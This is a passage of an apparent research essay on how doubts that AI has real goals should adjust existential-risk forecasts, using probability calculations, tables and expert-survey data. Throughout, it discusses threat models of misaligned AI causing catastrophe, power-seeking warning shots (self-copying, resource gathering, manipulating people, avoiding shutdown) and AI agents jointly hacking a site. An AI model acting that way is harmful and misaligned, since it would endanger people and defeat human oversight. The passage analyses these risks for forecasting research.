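*If the explanatory claim is true*, describing AI systems in terms of goals predicts what they do no better than other descriptions. The forecaster then loses one reason to expect group A scenarios, which is that power helps with almost any objective. With factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 1, the groups contribute 3, 1.8 and 3 percentage points, for a new estimate of 7.8%. The 0.6 is the most debatable factor. A forecaster who explains AI behavior by role-play instead of goals, and expects agents to meet many situations that resemble stories about rebellious machines, could choose 1.2 instead, which would give an estimate of 10.8%.

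*If the behavioural claim is true*, AI systems can't reliably steer toward an outcome through long tasks and changing conditions. Multiplying the three groups' shares of the estimate by 0.1, 0.5 and 1 leaves 0.5, 1 and 3 percentage points, for a new estimate of 4.5%. Some futures without a group A catastrophe would still have another kind, but at these probabilities that adds only about 0.2 points.

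A mathematical argument supports a low f_A in this last case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes when human preferences are too complex to write down in full. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system provably causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, so the danger comes from competence. A system that loses track of its task would be much less dangerous in the paper's sense. But the argument depends on what the system optimises and how well, not on whether it has a mind, so it gives no reason to lower f_A if only the metaphysical claim is true.

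The table repeats the calculation with different shares for group A. Groups B and C split the rest two to three, as before.

| Form of deflationism | Factors for A, B, C | Group A is one third | Group A is half | Group A is three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Explanatory | 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Behavioural | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 5.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

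The estimate depends most on the form of deflationism. If group A accounts for half of the risk, moving from the metaphysical to the behavioural claim lowers the estimate by 5.5 points. The published surveys and estimates leave open a range of roughly a third to three quarters for group A's share. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate by 2.9 points under the behavioural claim and not at all under the metaphysical one. The next most important input is f_A. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 in the behavioural row would raise the middle estimate from 4.5% to 7%. Doubling f_B from 0.5 to 1 would add only one point.

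Someone who is convinced that AI has "no real goals" but unsure how much follows from that can average the rows, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that only the metaphysical claim is true, a 30% chance that the explanatory claim is also true but the behavioural claim is not, and a 20% chance that the behavioural claim is true. If group A accounts for half of the risk, their new estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 7.8% + 0.2 × 4.5%, or about 8.2%.

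### What the estimate already includes

The example assumed that the forecaster had previously given deflationism no weight. Most people who estimate AI risk have given it some, even if they didn't use the word. *AI Probability Trees* reports a conversation in which Katja Grace, first author of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, estimated the risk step by step. For the step about how agent-like advanced AI would be, she gave a probability between 60% and 90%. She could imagine a world with some impressive agents in which most of the AI thinking still happened in tools that people used. Carlsmith's estimate also includes such doubts, because his first two premises cover whether people will be able to build systems that plan, and whether they will want to. A deflationist who lowers an estimate like these because AI may never become agent-like counts the same doubt twice.

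The rule for checking what an estimate already includes is that it must equal the average of two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each condition is:

P(A) = p × P(A | deflationism is true) + (1 − p) × P(A | deflationism is false)

Here P(A) is the probability of a group A catastrophe and p is the forecaster's confidence in deflationism. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the behavioural claim and thinks misaligned-goal catastrophes are impossible if it is true, but still gives them a 5% probability overall. The whole 5% has to come from the 20% chance that the claim is false, so the forecaster must believe the risk is 25% in that case.

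They may be happy with that. If 25% seems far too high to them, at least one of their other numbers has to change:

- They could be less sure of the claim. At 50% confidence, the 5% requires a risk of only 10% if the claim is false.
- They could accept that some misaligned-goal catastrophes are possible even if the claim is true, perhaps because a system that controls missiles needs only ten minutes.
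- They could lower the 5%. If they think the risk is 10% when the claim is false, their estimate for group A should be 2%, and their total should be 7% and not 10%.

Someone who is 98% sure that deflationism is true, and thinks it rules out group A, cannot consistently give group A a probability above 2%, even if they consider catastrophe certain when deflationism is false.

Forecasters do make mistakes of this kind, though careful ones don't make many. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters, participants gave 647 sets of answers, each containing the probabilities of catastrophe, of some earlier event, and of catastrophe given that event. The organisers asked people to revise any answers that contradicted each other. Six sets were never revised or were still contradictory after revision. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*,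 the full account of the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say they also dropped seven sets that implied catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the event didn't happen.

The same rule limits how far an estimate can move. In the next table, the forecaster again starts with 5, 2 and 3 points for the three groups. If the behavioural claim is true, a group A catastrophe is a tenth as likely as if the claim is false, and a group B catastrophe is half as likely.

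| Confidence in the claim beforehand | Group A if it is false | Group A if it is true | New total if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 17.9% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 26.3% | 2.6% | 7.4% |

The forecasters most convinced of deflationism should lower their estimates least if it is proved, because they have already allowed for it, but they would have to raise them most if it turned out to be false. The forecaster who is 90% confident in it would then have to raise the estimate for group A from 5% to about 26%.

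There is also a limit on how far the estimate can rise. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional Trees* that an estimate conditional on an event can't exceed the original estimate divided by the probability of that event. Someone who is 80% sure of deflationism therefore can't claim that its truth would multiply the risk from group C by more than 1.25.

Recent events should lower confidence in the behavioural claim. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. Suppose the forecaster who was 80% sure of the behavioural claim thinks such an event is twice as likely if the claim is false. Their odds on the claim fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so they should now be 67% sure. If they still think the risk from group A is 25% when the claim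 is false and zero when it is true, their estimate for group A rises from 5% to 8.3%. The ratio of two is invented, and someone who thinks one intrusion is weak evidence about longer tasks should use a smaller one.

*Math for AI safety* also notes that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature to a person who chooses goals and pursues them for decades. The behavioural claim could therefore be false for tasks that last a day and true for tasks that last a year. A forecaster could use a separate f_A for each limit on how long AI can steer, with a low value if the limit is an hour and a value near 1 if it is ten years.

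### Indirect effects

In the worked example, f_C was always 1, because goal-free scenarios don't need a system that steers. That value covers only the direct effect of deflationism, which could also change how capable AI is in general, how many people use it and how careful they are.

The behavioural claim might lower the risk from group C. If AI systems get lost in long problems, they may also be worse at the science needed to give a good answer about pathogens. A chatbot that can plan a whole experiment before it replies is more useful to a terrorist than one that can't, even if both only answer questions. Weak agents would also be less able to take over the work of companies and ministries, and if people didn't depend on AI for that work, they would find it easier to reverse a gradual loss of influence. If f_C were 0.8, the behavioural estimate would be 3.9% instead of 4.5%.

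Belief in deflationism could increase the risk, whether or not deflationism is true. Governments that become convinced AI is only a tool might drop safety rules, and companies might deploy systems faster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some evidence for this. In its survey, experts who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals tended to want faster development. Experts were also asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Average agreement was 3.4 out of 5 among those who wanted advanced AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. These are correlations between opinions, so they don't show that persuading someone of deflationism would make them less careful.

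The Delphi study's figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 1.75 times as high without new precautions as with pragmatic ones, which allows a rough guess at the effect of relaxing precautions. If the 10% estimate assumed pragmatic precautions and people then abandoned them all, f_C might be about 1.75. The behavioural estimate would then be 0.5 + 1 + 5.25, or about 6.8%, which is still below 10%. To bring the estimate back up to 10%, f_C would have to be 2.8 under the behavioural claim, or 1.7 under the explanatory claim.

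The study's threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction, so the ratio might not apply to worse disasters. But substantial danger could remain even if AI with goals of its own posed no risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives five risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with the precautions in place, and AI pursuing its own goals is not among them.

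If only the metaphysical claim is true, relaxing precautions makes catastrophe more likely. The machines are unchanged, so group A does not become less likely to offset the rise in group C. Group A could even become more likely, because people would stop guarding against conflicting goals that still have all their effects. If people took a proof that AI has no mind as proof that it was safe, and both groups became 20% more likely as a result, the estimate would rise from 10% to 11.6%.

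People might also react sensibly. A safety team that no longer had to worry about misaligned systems could spend its time on pathogen screening or cybersecurity, which would lower f_B and f_C. Nobody has measured which reaction is more likely, so a forecaster should first report the estimate with people's behaviour unchanged, and then any adjustment for indirect effects separately.

### The survey of 111 experts

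No published survey seems to ask people how their estimate would change if AI had no goals. Field's survey covers a similar subject. It went to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Of those who replied, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". The average rating for that statement was 3.06, close to neutral, and 37% of respondents agreed with it. Industry respondents agreed most (3.50) and safety researchers least (2.57).

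Field found that the answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought AI would lack its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. In the second, people expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

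We would expect that pattern if deflationism lowered people's estimates, but also if something else influenced both opinions, such as familiarity with the subject. Among people who knew the idea of instrumental convergence (that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on), 29% thought AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not having encountered the arguments. People who already think of AI as a tool may also see no reason to read about them.

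The wording is also a problem, because people could agree that AI will lack "its own goals" for different reasons. They might think that it won't have a mind, that goals don't explain what it does, that it will lose track of long tasks, or that people will choose its goals. The last reason isn't deflationism, and it is consistent with every group B scenario.

Agreeing with the statement doesn't imply a low estimate. While 37% of respondents agreed with it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% must have agreed with both statements if the same people answered both. Some of them may have had groups B and C in mind. When asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

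The survey offers weak evidence about the metaphysical claim. In it, 57% agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. Field reports that this opinion had little correlation with the others, including opinions about whether AI is dangerous. If views about minds were driving views about risk, the correlation would probably be stronger. But having a welfare isn't the same as having goals, and the few safety researchers surveyed agreed with the statement more strongly (4.29) than academics (3.29) or people in industry (3.21).

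### The sceptics and the concerned forecasters

The 2023 collaboration has an advantage over Field's survey because its participants gave probabilities. The median probability of severe harm from AI within a thousand years was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. But these figures cover misuse and accidents as well as AI that acts against people, so they don't measure belief that AI will have goals of its own.

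The forecasts suggest that most of the sceptics weren't relying on an argument that AI could never be dangerous. An argument that machines can't have goals would apply in 2900 as much as today, but the sceptics, whose median for severe harm before 2100 was only 7.6%, gave 12% to the following century and 20% to the period from 2200 to 3023.

An appendix to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is more useful for dividing the risk, because it gives both groups' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from three kinds of cause. The last column uses unrounded medians.

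| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| Powerful AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| Powerful AI causes it without anyone's intent | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |

If we add up the medians, which is only a rough guide, extinction that AI intends makes up 77% of the concerned group's total and about a third of the sceptics'. Those are close to the highest and lowest shares in the worked example. Group A's share could be larger in both cases, because the last row includes side effects. One of the question's examples, profit-maximising AI that releases so much carbon dioxide that people can't live on Earth, would belong to group A.

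With these shares, assuming behavioural deflationism would lower the concerned group's estimate from 20% to about 5.5% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.07%. The concerned group's estimate would still be about 46 times the sceptics' original one, so the groups can't be disagreeing only about whether AI will have goals.

The ratios support this too. If the sceptics differed from the concerned group only in doubting that AI would have goals, the two groups should have given similar answers about deliberate misuse. Instead the sceptics' median was 18 times lower. They had other reasons for optimism that apply whether an AI or a person wants to do the killing, such as expecting slow progress in robotics and slow adoption of new technology by companies. But they gave a median of 4%, twice the concerned group's, to a future in which people use AI to make life miserable without mass death,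 such as a global surveillance state.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that dangerous goals were an important source of disagreement, but many of the sceptics' arguments were not deflationist. The sceptics tended to agree that AI could develop dangerous goals, and only doubted that such goals were much more likely than harmless ones. Some expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, while others expected agents that people or other AI systems would keep under control. One sceptic thought extinction would require AI to become sentient, but then added that "you might just call it independent agency", which changes the claim from a metaphysical one to a behavioural one. The same person gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction.

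### Conditional forecasts about AI behaviour

*Conditional Trees* comes closest to the missing question. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how their estimates of extinction from AI would change after various events. One was a "power-seeking warning shot" by 2050, in which developers have to try to disable an expensive AI system because of behavior such as gathering resources, copying itself or manipulating people.

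The five experts in the study who estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 put it at 17% on average. They would multiply their estimates by an average of 1.4 if the warning shot happened (to about 24%) and 0.6 if it didn't (to about 10%).

With 0.6 in the formula, group A must have made up at least 40% of their estimate if the whole fall came from that group, because removing a smaller share would leave more than 60%. But the lack of a warning shot doesn't mean that AI has no goals. Perhaps nobody built advanced AI, or the systems sought power without anyone noticing. Five people are also too few to represent experts in general, and McCaslin and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the ratings.

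The 2023 collaboration asked a similar question with an earlier date, and the effect was much smaller. The question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they didn't, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk by 2100 only from 25% to about 23%. Failing to find a dangerous ability by 2030 is weak evidence about whether AI will have it in 2060. Proof that AI could *never* have it would presumably change these forecasts much more.

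### Questions that would measure the effect

A better survey would ask separately about what AI does and what it is. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI is involved, did this with simple questions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI systems they use can make plans and work towards goals, and how far the systems can exercise self-control. They were asked separately whether the systems can feel pain or pleasure, so a participant could rate AI high on planning and self-control but zero on feeling.

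The following questions would supply every number in the formula. "Catastrophe" here means an existential catastrophe.

1. How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100?
2. Divide that probability among four kinds of catastrophe: (A) those that would not happen if every AI system steered only towards what its operator intended; (B) those that would still happen then, but need AI able to pursue a goal over many steps; (C) those that could happen even if AI only produced outputs on request; and any that you can't classify.
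3. How likely is each of these statements to be true of all AI systems built by 2100?
   - They have no real beliefs, desires or goals, however they behave.
   - Describing them as having goals predicts their behaviour in new situations no better than the best description that doesn't mention goals.
   - They can't keep working towards an outcome for more than a month while people are trying to stop them.
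4. Suppose you learned that the first statement was true. How likely would each kind of catastrophe be? How likely would each be if it were false? Answer the same questions for the other two statements.
5. Answer question 4 again, assuming first that companies and governments take the same precautions as you now expect, and then that they learn what you have learned and react to it.

The survey should present the third statement with several periods, such as a day, a month and a year, because agency comes in degrees. For the first statement, it should also tell half of the respondents that AI systems will behave exactly as the respondents had expected. This half should then give the same answers for "true" and "false" if precautions stay the same. If the other half lower their estimates for group A, they are treating the absence of a mind as evidence about behaviour, and a follow-up question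 could ask which behaviour they expect to change.

Every respondent should answer all the questions, so that the software could check each person's answers for consistency. In the AI Impacts survey, different people saw different versions. Suppose a respondent gives group A 5% in question 2, is 40% sure of the third statement, and gives group A 1% if that statement is true and 13% if it is false. The last three answers imply 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 13%, or 8.2%, for group A. The software would then show the respondent the 5% and the 8.2% and prompt them to choose which number to change.

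Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three warning about technology or AI and one an ordinary news article, and found that none changed opinions much. None of the texts argued for deflationism. A new experiment could give some respondents a case for the metaphysical claim and others a case for the behavioural one before they answer questions 1 and 2, to test whether only the behavioural case lowers their estimates.
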